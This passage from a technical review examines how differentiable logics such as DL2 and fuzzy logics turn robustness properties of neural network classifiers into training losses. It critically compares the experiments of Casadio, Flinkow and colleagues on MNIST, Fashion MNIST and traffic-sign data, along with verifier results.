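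A hyper-rectangle, or box, is a region with a constant lower and upper bound in each coordinate. An ε-cube is a box whose sides all have length 2ε. PGD can clip inputs to any other box in the same way.

One could instead translate the entire implication into a loss. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) does this for DL2 by rewriting the implication as "not P, or Q" and multiplying the losses of the two parts. In the example above, "x is outside the ball" has a loss of 0.1 − t, and the SR constraint has a loss of 2t − 0.05 for t above 0.025. Their product is largest at t = 0.0625, but the worst violation is at t = 0.1, where the product falls to zero (apart from DL2's constant for exact ties). Restricting the search to the ball avoids this distortion.

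| Condition on the inputs | Within the fragment? | Possible rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1 | yes | not needed |
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower (ACAS Xu) | yes | not needed |
| The other aircraft is slower than one's own | no, one bound depends on another input | a larger box |
| The network is more than 90% confident at x | no, the condition mentions the network | move it into Q |
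| x and x′ are any two inputs within ε of each other | no, one input bounds the other | use x and the offset x′ − x |

The ACAS Xu condition in the second row belongs to the "clear of conflict" rule. It requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, a speed of at least 1,145 feet per second for one's own aircraft and a speed of at most 60 feet per second for the other. The angles can take any permitted value. Flinkow and colleagues state these limits correctly, but list the 60 feet per second as a lower bound of the box. Searching that box would cover fast aircraft instead of slow ones. Unlike an ε-cube, this region doesn't depend on a data point, so every training step searches the same box.

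The framework translates "and" in P as the intersection of two regions, "or" as their union and "not" as the complement. Any non-empty intersection of boxes is a box, but a union usually isn't. The implementation stores one lower and one upper bound per coordinate, so a user would have to search a union one box at a time.

The smallest box that contains every input satisfying a condition such as "the other aircraft is slower than one's own" also contains inputs that violate it. If both speeds range from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, half of the box violates the condition. Training on the whole box imposes the rule on inputs where it may be wrong, while training on a smaller box inside the region leaves out some relevant inputs. Flinkow and colleagues mention that a convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set of points, would describe input regions more accurately but would take a lot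 of computation to construct.

A constraint can still depend on the network's confidence even though P cannot mention the network. "If P(x) and the network is confident, then Q" means the same as "if P(x), then the network is not confident or Q", which is within the fragment because its P doesn't mention the network. A network can satisfy this constraint by becoming less confident, so training still needs the prediction loss.

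### Robustness over all pairs of inputs

A property of pairs compares the network's outputs for two inputs, neither of which has to be a data point. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, study robustness of this kind. Requiring the same class for every pair within ε would rule out almost every useful classifier, so they apply the requirement only when the network is confident about one of the two inputs:

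for all x and x′, if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i and conf(f(x)) > κ, then f(x) and f(x′) have the same class

Here conf is the highest softmax probability, κ is a threshold, and each coordinate has its own tolerance εᵢ. Near a boundary between classes, the network can change its prediction as long as its confidence is low on both sides.

To check this property, Athavale and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one network with twice as many inputs, but the limit on |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| makes the bounds on one input depend on the other. Wurm removes this kind of dependence in a proof about SR over all pairs by writing x′ as x + z, where every coordinate of z lies between −ε and ε. If x also has constant bounds, x and z together form a box, and the doubled network computes f(x) and f(x + z).

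The property fits the fragment of Flinkow and colleagues after this change of variables, with the confidence condition moved into Q. A training search would then have to cover the whole input space, most of which looks nothing like the data. For MNIST, the search would have 1,568 coordinates, and a typical point would be random pixels. Athavale and colleagues verify networks for the property but don't train them for it.

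The verifier Marabou can't handle softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replace softmax with an approximation made of straight segments, based on the leading class's advantage over its strongest rival. They bound the error at 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten. For example, if a ten-class network gives one class 75%, a single rival almost all of the rest and the other eight almost nothing, the approximate confidence is only about 25%. The method is therefore much more informative for two classes than for a ten-class problem like MNIST.

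Their networks had at most 50 neurons and used tables of personal data rather than images. For a network that classified credit risks with 71% accuracy, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. A network whose confidence never reaches 0.75 would automatically count as robust above that threshold, so the proof means more if many inputs exceed it.

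A related fairness check shows that a proof can take much longer than finding a counterexample. The property required that changing a person's recorded ethnicity not change a confident prediction of reoffending. Marabou took 26 seconds to find a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 0.99, and 171 minutes to prove that none existed at 0.999.

### Which inputs count as nearby

The maximum-coordinate distance suits verifiers because its ball is a box, so two linear inequalities per pixel describe it completely. Wurm notes that the sum of the coordinate changes also gives linear constraints, but the Euclidean distance doesn't. The Euclidean ball is the set where Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ≤ ε², and the squares prevent a verifier from treating each ReLU pattern as a linear problem. Wurm shows that checking CR or SR is at least as hard with the Euclidean distance as with the maximum-coordinate distance.

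In 2021, Casadio and colleagues reported that complete verifiers such as Marabou, which always reach an answer given enough time, generally couldn't handle Euclidean balls, so users had to rely on incomplete tools such as ERAN, which may fail to reach an answer. Very few tools could verify robustness to rotations.

Some methods can handle Euclidean balls. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which has won recent verification competitions, enclose a network's output between linear functions. For a linear function with weights wᵢ, the largest change is ε · Σ|wᵢ| over a cube and ε · √(Σwᵢ²) over a Euclidean ball, so both are easy to compute. The resulting bounds may still be too loose to prove the property.

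Euclidean distance adds little difficulty to training. If PGD moves an image too far, the program shortens the whole perturbation to length ε. Rotations are even easier to search because the program can try many values of a single angle instead of searching over 784 pixel values. They are harder to verify because the rotated pixels depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, which are not linear.

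The same ε also permits very different changes under different distances. In Euclidean distance, a corner of a cube in 784 dimensions is √784 · ε = 28ε from its center, so a Euclidean ball needs a radius of 2.8 to contain the whole cube for ε = 0.1. That ball also contains images in which seven pixels have changed from black to white, since these are only √7 ≈ 2.65 from the original.

None of these distances measures whether two images show the same thing. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel leaves it the same digit, but can change pixels at the edge of a stroke from nearly black to nearly white, which puts the two images a maximum-coordinate distance close to 1 apart. The closest MNIST images with different labels are only 0.737 apart, so for some images, a cube large enough to include the shifted version would also include a different digit.

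Casadio and colleagues warn that training on such balls can make a network ignore differences that matter. Data augmentation often uses more meaningful changes, such as rotations, shifts and different color palettes, but usually samples them without looking for the worst case. Casadio and colleagues suggest that methods from each approach could be used in the other. For text, distance is even less reliable, because the ball around a sentence's numerical representation may contain no other valid sentence.

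### Giving "for all" a meaning in the logic

DL2 handles "for all" in its search procedure, outside the logic. Ślusarz and colleagues designed the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL) as a common language for DL2, STL and the fuzzy logics, and LDL itself includes "for all" and "exists". Over a finite set, LDL treats "for all" as an "and" over all the elements, as in QLL. Over an infinite set, it assigns the variable a probability distribution with density p and evaluates the formula near its worst point.

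In LDL, larger values are truer, so the worst point x_min is where the formula's value g(x) is smallest. The value of "for all" is

lim (γ → 0) ∫ p(x) g(x) dx

where the integral covers a ball of radius γ around x_min. "Exists" uses the point where g is largest.

As printed, this definition gives zero for any ordinary density, because the integral shrinks to zero with the ball. Every "for all" formula would then be true in DL2, where zero means "true", and false in the fuzzy logics, where zero means "false". Dividing the integral by the probability of the small ball fixes the definition. If g is continuous at x_min and p is positive there, the value is then g(x_min). The distribution no longer affects the result, and "for all" becomes the exact minimum, or M when we measure loss instead of truth.

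This meaning allows formulas to nest "for all" and "exists" freely, but with some definitions of "and", logically equivalent formulas can have different losses. Suppose constraint A has a loss of 0.3 at one input and zero at another, while B has losses of zero and 0.2 at the same two inputs. With DL2's sum, "for all x, A and B" has a loss of 0.3, while "for all x, A, and for all x, B" has a loss of 0.5. Both are zero for the same networks, but the first version needs one search and the second needs two. For CR on MNIST, the first version needs one search against all nine rival classes, while the second needs a separate search against each. Ślusarz and colleagues find that only Gödel's logic gives the same value for both versions, because its "and" is a minimum.

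They also prove that DL2 with these quantifiers is sound, meaning that any formula with the value "true" has a proof in a standard logical system. The theorem relies on the exact minimum, which training doesn't compute. In their experiments, they used random samples instead and left the search for minima to future work.

Computer-checked proofs have taken longer to include quantifiers. According to 2024 slides from the Topos Institute, the Coq formalisation of LDL did not yet include them. *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq* reports work on a new definition by Capucci that uses measure theory, the mathematics behind integrals and probabilities. *Quantifiers for differentiable logics in Rocq (Extended Abstract)*, by Marulanda Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, also reports work on adding quantifiers to the formalisation.

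The *Quantifiers* page of the Vehicle software's documentation already lists "for all" over infinite sets as fully supported for training, but only partially supported for verification.

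## Experiments that vary the definition trained for

A stronger definition of robustness may not be the better one to train for, because a network can fail to learn it and end up less robust than one that has learned a weaker definition well. Casadio and colleagues compared the definitions experimentally, using DL2's rules to translate each one into a loss, so the choice of logic can't explain the differences between their networks. They note that Fischer and colleagues had already implemented several robustness constraints but did not indicate how well each one worked.

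The network trained for LR performed best on most measures of robustness. However, the settings made LR much stricter than SR, which may explain the result better than LR's logical form does.

### Data, networks and settings

The study used two image datasets. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, in ten classes. The other is a reduced version of GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. It has 12,660 training and 4,170 test images, all grayscale and 48 × 48 pixels, from ten of the roughly 40 original classes.

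Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and an output layer of ten scores, which Casadio and colleagues limited to the range from −100 to 100. They attacked networks with 100 hidden units. For the verifier Marabou, they trained networks with 30 hidden units, which cuts the number of on-off patterns from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2³⁰, or about a billion, and checked 200 test images per network. The attack and verification results describe different networks, so the gap between them doesn't show how many violations the attack missed.

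All the networks trained for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 128 images. The optimiser was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The tolerance ε was 0.1, and distance meant the largest change in any coordinate. For the networks with 100 hidden units, the next table gives the loss used in each training method and the accuracy on clean test images.

| Training | Loss | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs |
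|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | cross-entropy on the original images | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation (random) | the same, with two random copies of each image added | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation (FGSM) | the same, with two attacked copies of each image added | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | cross-entropy at PGD's input only | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| AR | cross-entropy at x̂ + 0.2 · cross-entropy at PGD's input | 87.6% | 92.4% |
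| SR, δ = 10 | cross-entropy at x̂ + 0.2 · SR loss at PGD's input | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| SCR, η = 0.52 | cross-entropy at x̂ + 0.2 · SCR loss at PGD's input | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| LR, L = 10 | cross-entropy at x̂ + 0.2 · LR loss at PGD's input | 86.6% | 93.1% |

FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) is a single-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. AR (adversarial robustness) is a control that uses the same weights and search as the three constraint losses, but with cross-entropy in place of a DL2 loss.

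The constraint losses cost little accuracy. The largest drop was 1.6 percentage points, for LR on Fashion MNIST, and on the traffic signs the LR and SR networks were slightly more accurate than the baseline. Adversarial training cost 3.1 points on Fashion MNIST and 8.9 on the traffic signs. (The 2021 paper speaks of an 11-point drop, which matches the gap to the FGSM-augmented network.)

Adversarial training probably lost accuracy because it had no clean-image term. The AR control also applies cross-entropy to attacked images, but it keeps a full-weight term for the clean image and gives the attacked one a weight of 0.2. It lost 0.6 points of accuracy on Fashion MNIST and none on the traffic signs. A comparison between adversarial training and SR therefore reflects the effects of both these weights and the constraint.

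### Results under attack

Casadio and colleagues attacked each network with PGD at a range of sizes and measured CSec, the share of images around which the attack finds no violation. They refer to SR, SCR and LR attacks, but the 2021 paper defines PGD as a search that raises the prediction loss, whichever constraint is being tested. On that definition, an SR attack and an LR attack on the same network would produce the same image, and the constraint would only determine whether that image counts as a violation.

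They present the results as graphs and draw the following conclusions:

- The LR-trained network had higher CSec than the SR-trained network against both SR and LR attacks. Its CSec for SR was 100%.
- Both networks had lower CSec against LR attacks than against any other.
- Training for SCR did not improve CSec for SR, and training for SR did not improve CSec for SCR.
- Against SR attacks, SR training was almost as good as adversarial training and generally better than AR.
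- Networks trained with data augmentation did worse than the baseline.

Casadio and colleagues read the second result as confirmation that stronger properties are harder to obtain, but for LR and SR the result follows from the settings. SR allows each score to change by up to 10. LR allows a change of up to 10 times the distance, so its limit is 1 at ε = 0.1 and reaches 10 only if a pixel changes from black to white. Every input that violates SR therefore violates LR too, so CSec for LR can't be higher than CSec for SR on the same perturbed images. The settings don't determine the comparison between LR and SCR.

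The advantage of SR training over AR training also needs careful interpretation, because the test measures SR, the constraint that the SR network was trained on. AR training aims for the correct class, so a test of CR might have favored it.

### Results from the verifier

The 2022 version of the paper adds proofs with Marabou. For each property, the table shows the share of the 200 Fashion MNIST images for which Marabou proved that the property holds for every input in the ball around the image.

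| Trained for | SR (δ = 10) | CR | LR (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| SR | 65.8% | 2% | 0% |
| LR | 100% | 34% | 0% |

The baseline networks satisfied each property for between 0 and 1.5% of the images. The network trained for LR satisfied SR for 97% of the traffic sign images.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one, and they recommend training for LR even if SR will be verified. The difference between 65.8% and 100% is far too large to come from the choice of 200 images. (No whole number of images out of 200 gives 65.8%, but 131 out of 199 does, so that figure may leave out one image.) Training from a different random start could still change the results, and the paper gives one figure per network without a spread over repeated runs.

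The evidence from SCR and CR is much weaker. SCR training achieved CR for 2% of the images (four images), and the baseline's best figure was 1.5% (three images). Casadio and colleagues describe this as an improvement, though an order of magnitude smaller than the one for LR and SR. If the baseline's 1.5% is its figure for CR, the improvement is one image.

Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness scored 34% on classification robustness, compared with 2% for networks trained for strong classification robustness. The definitions' logical strength does not predict this, since Lipschitz robustness does not imply classification robustness unless the correct class has a sufficient lead over the others. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't follow from their theory.

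### The LR network had a tighter bound

The constraints differed in both form and parameter values. LR(0.1, 10) implies SR with δ = εL = 0.1 · 10 = 1, but the SR network was trained with δ = 10. The LR network's bound was therefore ten times as tight at the edge of the ball. Casadio and colleagues don't discuss this difference or test the consequences below, but both follow from their published settings.

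The difference in form between LR and SR may have disappeared during training. The LR loss at an input x′ is the change in the output minus 10 times the distance from x̂, cut off at zero. Distance here is the largest change in any pixel, so changing a single pixel by 0.1 puts x′ at a distance of 0.1. PGD, as the 2021 paper defines it, moves pixels by ε at each step, so its first step normally reaches this distance. There, the LR loss is the change in the output minus 1, which is the same as the SR loss with δ = 1.

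| Change in the output at distance 0.1 | SR loss, δ = 10 | LR loss, L = 10 | SR loss, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 | 5 | 14 | 14 |

If the output changes by 8, the constraint doesn't correct the study's SR network, whose limit is 10, but it still corrects the LR network, whose limit is 1. Once both losses are positive, they have the same gradient with respect to the weights, because the limits are constants. The two constraints therefore differ only in when they stop correcting the network. If PGD's inputs nearly always lay at the full distance, "training for LR" in this experiment was in effect training for SR with δ = 1.

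Training a network for SR with δ = 1, or for LR with L = 100, could separate the two explanations. If the SR network also satisfied SR(0.1, 10) for every image, the tighter bound would be enough to explain the result.

The bound would also explain why 34% of the images have CR. A lead of more than 2δ protects the predicted class, so a network that has learned to keep changes below 1 protects every correctly classified image with a lead above 2, while a network that only keeps changes below 10 is guaranteed to protect only those with a lead above 20. This fits the results for the SR-trained network, for which Marabou proved SR around 65.8% of the images but CR around only 2%.

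This makes the column of zeros for LR less surprising. Suppose a score changes 50 times as fast as the input in its most sensitive direction, throughout the ball. At the edge of the ball, the score has changed by 50 · 0.1 = 5, so SR with δ = 10 holds, but LR with L = 10 fails at every distance. A network that behaved this way around every image would satisfy SR for 100% of them and LR for none, as the LR-trained network did. Some zeros may also be due to the verifier's limits, because Casadio and colleagues describe LR as not yet feasible for tools such as Marabou.

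### Raw scores in place of probabilities

The constraints also applied to raw scores instead of probabilities. The paper's formula for cross-entropy takes the logarithm of these scores, but a negative score has no logarithm, so the program presumably applied softmax only inside the prediction loss, as standard software does.

On that scale, δ = 10 is a loose limit. Suppose the true class's score is 20 higher than that of its only serious rival, so softmax gives the true class a probability of more than 99.9999%. SR still allows the true class's score to fall by 10 and the rival's to rise by 10, which would leave the two classes tied at 50%.

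For SCR the mismatch is worse, because a raw score of 0.52 on a scale that extends to 100 is easy to reach and doesn't ensure the right class. The constraint loss may have been zero for most inputs during training, which would explain why the SCR network did so little better than the baseline. The experiment therefore can't show whether training for SCR on probabilities helps a network satisfy CR.

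It also matters whether the constraints compared the output with the label, as in the 2021 definitions, or with f(x̂), as in the 2022 ones. The 2021 paper states that the experiments used its own definitions. If the networks were trained with the label version, LR at ε = 0.1 required the true class's score to stay between 0 and 2 throughout the ball, and every other score to stay between −1 and 1. No score could then move by more than 2, so SR with δ = 10 would hold automatically.

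The label version would also explain why no image satisfied LR, because it requires the scores at x̂ to match the label exactly. It would help explain why the LR network did best on CR, because training with it favors the correct class. The published descriptions are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

### Data augmentation against constraint losses

Data augmentation gave the highest accuracy on clean images in both data sets and the lowest robustness. In the attack graphs for the small networks, both augmented networks did worse than the baseline, which Casadio and colleagues call surprising. The one trained with random copies did worse than the one trained with FGSM copies, which they expected because random noise rarely produces harmful inputs. They report the same trends for SR, SCR and LR attacks.

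They then repeated the comparison with a much larger network from the DL2 paper. It has 18 layers and is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Augmentation now improved robustness over the baseline, which it had not done with the smaller network, but it still did worse than adversarial training and all the constraint losses. The networks trained with augmentation also had lower CSec for SCR than the network trained for SCR, which the 2022 paper takes as support for the claim that SCR is stronger than CR.

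Part of this gap probably comes from the inputs rather than the definitions. Training with the constraint losses ran a new PGD search on every pass, which gave up to 100 different inputs per image, each aimed at the network's current weights, whereas augmentation added only two copies. FGSM copies become less harmful as the weights change, unless they are recomputed. Training with the same copies and an SR loss, or with new PGD inputs and the ordinary loss, would show how much each difference matters. Adversarial training is close to the second of these, since it uses only cross-entropy with the original label, as augmentation does. It was among the most robust methods in the study, which suggests that the search matters more than the choice between a label and a logical constraint.

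Larger scores may also explain the fall below the baseline. The baseline was trained on 60,000 images in batches of 128, so it received about 46,900 weight updates in 100 passes. Adding two copies of each image triples the data set, so the same 100 passes give about 140,700 updates. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a network enlarges its raw scores on images it already classifies correctly, so longer training tends to produce larger scores. If all the scores double, every change in them doubles too, and the network fails SR with a fixed δ more often, although its decisions are the same. Training the baseline for 300 passes, or testing SR on probabilities, could confirm or rule out this explanation.

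### Whether constraint training is unstable

Casadio and colleagues cite *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) as reporting unstable performance when constraint-driven training is used as a defence against attacks, but they did not see this in their own experiments. The two studies differ too much for one to contradict the other. *PaRoT*, a software framework for certified training, encloses all the network's possible outputs for the ball in a simple shape and adds to the prediction loss 0.1 times the cross-entropy at the corner furthest from the true label. Casadio and colleagues instead apply a DL2 loss to an input that an attack has found.

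Ayers and colleagues trained six network designs on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.007. They used two kinds of enclosure, a box and a more flexible shape called a hybrid zonotope, and compared each result with an ordinary network. Error under a PGD attack was higher than the ordinary network's in 19 of the 24 comparisons, the same in four and lower in one. For the simplest MNIST network, it rose from 3.2% to 4.2% with boxes.

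Most of these increases are small, and they partly reflect lower accuracy on clean images. In the same example, the error on clean images rose from 1.8% to 3.2%, so the attack added 1.4 points to the ordinary network's error and 1.0 to the trained network's. In eight of the twelve MNIST comparisons, the attack added fewer errors to the trained network than to the ordinary one. Training also had little room to reduce the attack's effect, because the attack never added more than 1.4 points to an ordinary network's error on MNIST.

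The share of images proved robust varied much more. On MNIST, it was zero for every ordinary network. Training with boxes raised it to between 69.4% and 89.0%, depending on the design. Training with hybrid zonotopes raised it to 90.0% for one design but only 8.2% for another. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with boxes still had no images proved robust. Ayers and colleagues note that hybrid zonotopes did worse than expected on larger networks. They attribute minor differences from an earlier system to implementation details and random starting weights.

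In a separate experiment, they took a finished MNIST network and trained it further with boxes. Its error under attack fell from 2.30% to 1.47%, while its clean error rose from 1.70% to 2.88%. The retrained network's two figures are hard to reconcile, because an attack that can leave an image unchanged should never produce a lower error than the clean images do.

This work does show that results can depend heavily on the network design, even when the property and the loss stay the same. Casadio and colleagues tested the ranking of LR above SR mainly on networks with a single hidden layer, and their check with 18 layers tested data augmentation.

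### Other studies of Lipschitz training

Flinkow and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier only for SR, so they didn't test whether LR is a better target. Other work examines LR with different kinds of loss and raises the practical questions of how small L can be and which inputs the loss should include.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) considers a Lipschitz limit L over the whole input space and counts the pairs of training images from different classes that are incompatible with a given L. It notes that the limit may stop the training error from reaching zero unless L is large, for example above 4. If a score must be 1 on one image and 0 on another at distance d, L has to be at least 1/d. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 0.212 apart, which requires a similar L of at least 4.7. For MNIST, the distance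 is 0.737, so an L of 1.4 is enough.

To avoid this conflict, the paper defines robustness through a local Lipschitz constant around the training samples. In its experiments, this local measure correlates with the robustness that several existing training methods achieve. This doesn't show that training for the measure directly would work as well. The LR of Casadio and colleagues is also local, which may be why it reduced accuracy so little. A local constraint allows two images of different classes to have very different scores, as long as the change happens outside their ε-balls.

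*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds an LR penalty to the usual classification loss for classifiers that compare an input with learned examples of each class. The method draws a random neighbor of each training image by adding Gaussian noise, instead of running PGD, and penalizes the network if the output changes by more than L times the distance between the two images. This takes little computation. A larger L allows higher accuracy but gives less robustness, and a heavier weight on the penalty can reduce accuracy on clean images. According to the paper, the method doesn't guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant, because it penalizes violations only between an image and its sampled neighbor.

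Random neighbors have the same weakness here as in measuring CAcc. If a score depends linearly on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, random noise typically changes it about 1/28 as much as the most harmful change of the same Euclidean length. A penalty with L = 1 would therefore be zero for most random neighbors even if the score's Lipschitz constant were 10.

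## Experiments that vary the translation into a loss

Casadio and colleagues translated every definition with DL2. Other studies keep the property fixed and change the logic that turns it into a loss. Flinkow is the first author of all the comparisons below, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

The 2019 DL2 experiments compared training with and without a constraint but did not compare different logics. Some constraints already held in most cases without DL2. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) reports that a robustness constraint on pairs of Fashion MNIST images held in 94.5% of cases without DL2 and in 98.36% with it. The exception was a Lipschitz constraint, whose satisfaction rate rose from 5.62% to 99.78%.

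Flinkow and colleagues then compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics. They made learning harder by using only part of each data set and mislabelling 10% of the images. One constraint for CIFAR-10 encoded facts such as "a car is more like a truck than a dog" by requiring that, if the network gives "car" a probability of at least 0.1, it must rate "truck" at least as probable as "dog". The experiment applied this constraint only to images in the data set, with no ε-ball and no attack. In the table, a and b are the truth values of the two parts of "if A then B", and λ is the weight of the constraint loss.

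| Rule for "if A then B" | Accuracy | Constraint satisfied | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 79.06% | 48.65% | – |
| DL2 | 78.55% | 52.21% | 0.4 |
| Kleene-Dienes: max(1 − a, b) | 78.82% | 72.94% | 0.6 |
| Reichenbach: 1 − a + ab | 79.14% | 80.51% | 0.8 |
| Reichenbach with a² and b², then a square root | 78.31% | 90.74% | 1.6 |
| Łukasiewicz: min(1 − a + b, 1) | 76.06% | 87.75% | 6 |
| Goguen: b/a, or 1 if a ≤ b | 74.83% | 88.67% | 10 |

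The fuzzy rules all did better than DL2 here, but the weights differ by a factor of up to 25. Flinkow and colleagues think DL2's weak result is most likely due to a poor choice of weight. On Fashion MNIST, DL2 raised satisfaction from 84.31% to 89.15%, while two of the fuzzy rules lowered it to about 80%.

### Weighting the two losses

The same weight has different effects in different logics, because a DL2 loss has no upper limit while a fuzzy loss can't exceed 1. The 2023 study therefore tried 15 weights between 0 and 10 for each combination of data set, constraint and logic, and kept the weight with the best combined result, which took a lot of computation. The results didn't rise or fall steadily with the weight, and short training runs didn't reliably predict the best weight for long ones. With an unlucky choice of weights, a logic with poor gradients could beat one with good gradients.

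Later studies adjust the weights during training. One method is GradNorm, which treats the weights as quantities to learn and penalizes them when the gradient of either loss becomes too large or too small. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* uses a simpler rule, based on the lengths of the two gradients with respect to the network's weights:

λ = 0.5 · (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the constraint gradient)

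If the prediction gradient has length 2 and the constraint gradient has length 0.1, then λ is 10 and the weighted constraint gradient has length 1. The weighted constraint gradient is always half as long as the prediction gradient, unless the constraint gradient is zero, so multiplying the constraint loss by 100 would change nothing.

This removes differences of scale between logics, but it doesn't ensure that they reduce accuracy by the same amount. If one network is more robust and less accurate than another, its logic may be better, or the constraint may just have had more influence on training. Plotting accuracy against robustness for several weights per logic would help distinguish these explanations. The 2023 study plotted its results for every weight, but the later ones report a single weighting scheme.

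### Standard robustness under attack

The 2023 constraints had little effect on training when few images in the data set violated them. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) instead searched the ε-ball for violations, using an improved version of PGD that adapts its step size, and balanced the losses with GradNorm. The article, published in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025, uses SR rather than CR because CR involves argmax.

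The next table combines its results with those of Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework paper, which used ε = 0.3. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then CSec.

| Data and setting | No constraint | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1 | 99.17% / 0.02% | 92.97% / 80.82% | 91.02% / 93.47% |
| Fashion MNIST, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 | 89.79% / 0.02% | 79.22% / 58.14% | 75.23% / 86.89% |
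| MNIST, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05 | 99.30% / 0.49% | 96.96% / 92.38% | 86.27% / 92.18% |

Both logics raised CSec from almost nothing and lowered accuracy, but which one did better depends on the experiment. A network can score well on SR by giving nearly the same output for every image, so the most useful figure is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and around which the attack also fails. The published figures put limits on this share. DL2 did better in the last row. Its share is at least 89.3%, because the network misclassifies at most 3.04% of the images and the attack succeeds around at most 7.62%, while the share for fuzzy logic can't exceed its accuracy of 86.27%. Fuzzy logic did better in the first two rows. In the first row, its share is at least 84.4%, compared with at most 80.8% for DL2.

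The first row uses an unusually large ε. At this size, the balls around some differently labelled MNIST images overlap, so no network can be accurate, confident and robust on all of those images. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 can also reduce the contrast between a black pixel and a white one from 1 to 0.2.

SR contains a single comparison and no "and" or "or", so the experiment compares two ways of turning it into a loss. When the change in the output, d, exceeds δ, the DL2 loss is d − δ and the article's fuzzy loss is (d − δ)/(d + δ). The slope of each loss with respect to d shows how strongly training pushes d down before any weighting.

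| Change d, with δ = 0.1 | DL2 loss | DL2 slope | Fuzzy loss | Fuzzy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

The fuzzy loss has its largest gradient on small violations, and removing those is the quickest way to raise CSec, because CSec counts every violation equally. This may explain the higher CSec in the first two rows of results, but not the third row, where fuzzy logic lost 13 points of accuracy and gained nothing over DL2.

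Neither publication reports how much these figures vary across repeated runs. Both select the best of the final passes through the training data by performance on the test images, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

### Do good logical properties help?

The journal article also tested a constraint that combines "and" and "or", on the GTSRB traffic signs. The constraint divides the signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and requires each group's total probability to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The network may then confuse two speed limits, but it shouldn't give substantial probability to both a speed limit and a stop sign. An earlier poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) used the same constraint with a much larger ε.

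The next table compares the results with two theoretical properties of the logics, shadow-lifting and consistency. Consistency is the average truth value of formulas that are always true in ordinary logic. For example, "P or not P" averages 1 in Łukasiewicz's logic but 0.75 in Gödel's, where its value is the larger of p and 1 − p.

| Logic | Shadow-lifting | Consistency | CSec, ε = 16/255 | Constraint satisfied, ε = 0.6 |
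|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | – | 63.61% | 22.15% |
| DL2 | yes | – | 88.61% | 84.12% |
| Gödel | no | 0.60 | 93.58% | 99.39% |
| Łukasiewicz | no | 0.93 | 94.21% | 74.54% |
| Reichenbach (product) | yes | 0.79 | 92.77% | 79.76% |
| Yager | no | 0.75 | 93.08% | 90.06% |

Neither property predicts how the logics ranked. The two shadow-lifting logics came last at the smaller ε. Gödel's logic has the lowest consistency and sends a gradient to only one part of an "and", yet it came second at the smaller ε and first at ε = 0.6. Łukasiewicz's logic came first at the smaller ε and last at ε = 0.6. Accuracy stayed above 98% for every logic at the smaller ε, but at ε = 0.6 it fell from 56.73% to between 28% and 35%, so those networks were of little use as classifiers.

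Another difficulty is that a network can satisfy a constraint of the form "if A then B" by making A false. Flinkow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a two-part rule. One part applies if the network gives the even digits a high total probability, and the other applies if it gives the odd digits a high total probability. The data set is fairly balanced, so each condition should be false about half of the time. With Gödel's logic, both conditions were false about 95% of the time, so the network had mostly avoided the rule. With four other logics, including Łukasiewicz's and Reichenbach's, the even condition was always true and the odd condition never was. Only Kleene-Dienes came close to an even split, with the conditions false 52% and 55% of the time. A high CSec for such a constraint therefore means little unless we also know how often its condition was true.

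### What a verifier finds after the attack fails

All the robustness figures so far come from attacks. *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, a 2025 poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, compares such figures with proofs. It reports a CSec of 100% for MNIST networks trained with DL2 and with fuzzy logic at ε = 0.4. A verifier then checked 500 test images at three values of ε.

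| Training | ε | Proved / counted | Poster's percentage | Possible share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.2 | 384 / 413 | 92.98% | 76.8–94.2% |
| DL2 | 0.3 | 183 / 331 | 55.29% | 36.6–70.4% |
| DL2 | 0.4 | 73 / 356 | 20.51% | 14.6–43.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.2 | 368 / 397 | 92.70% | 73.6–94.2% |
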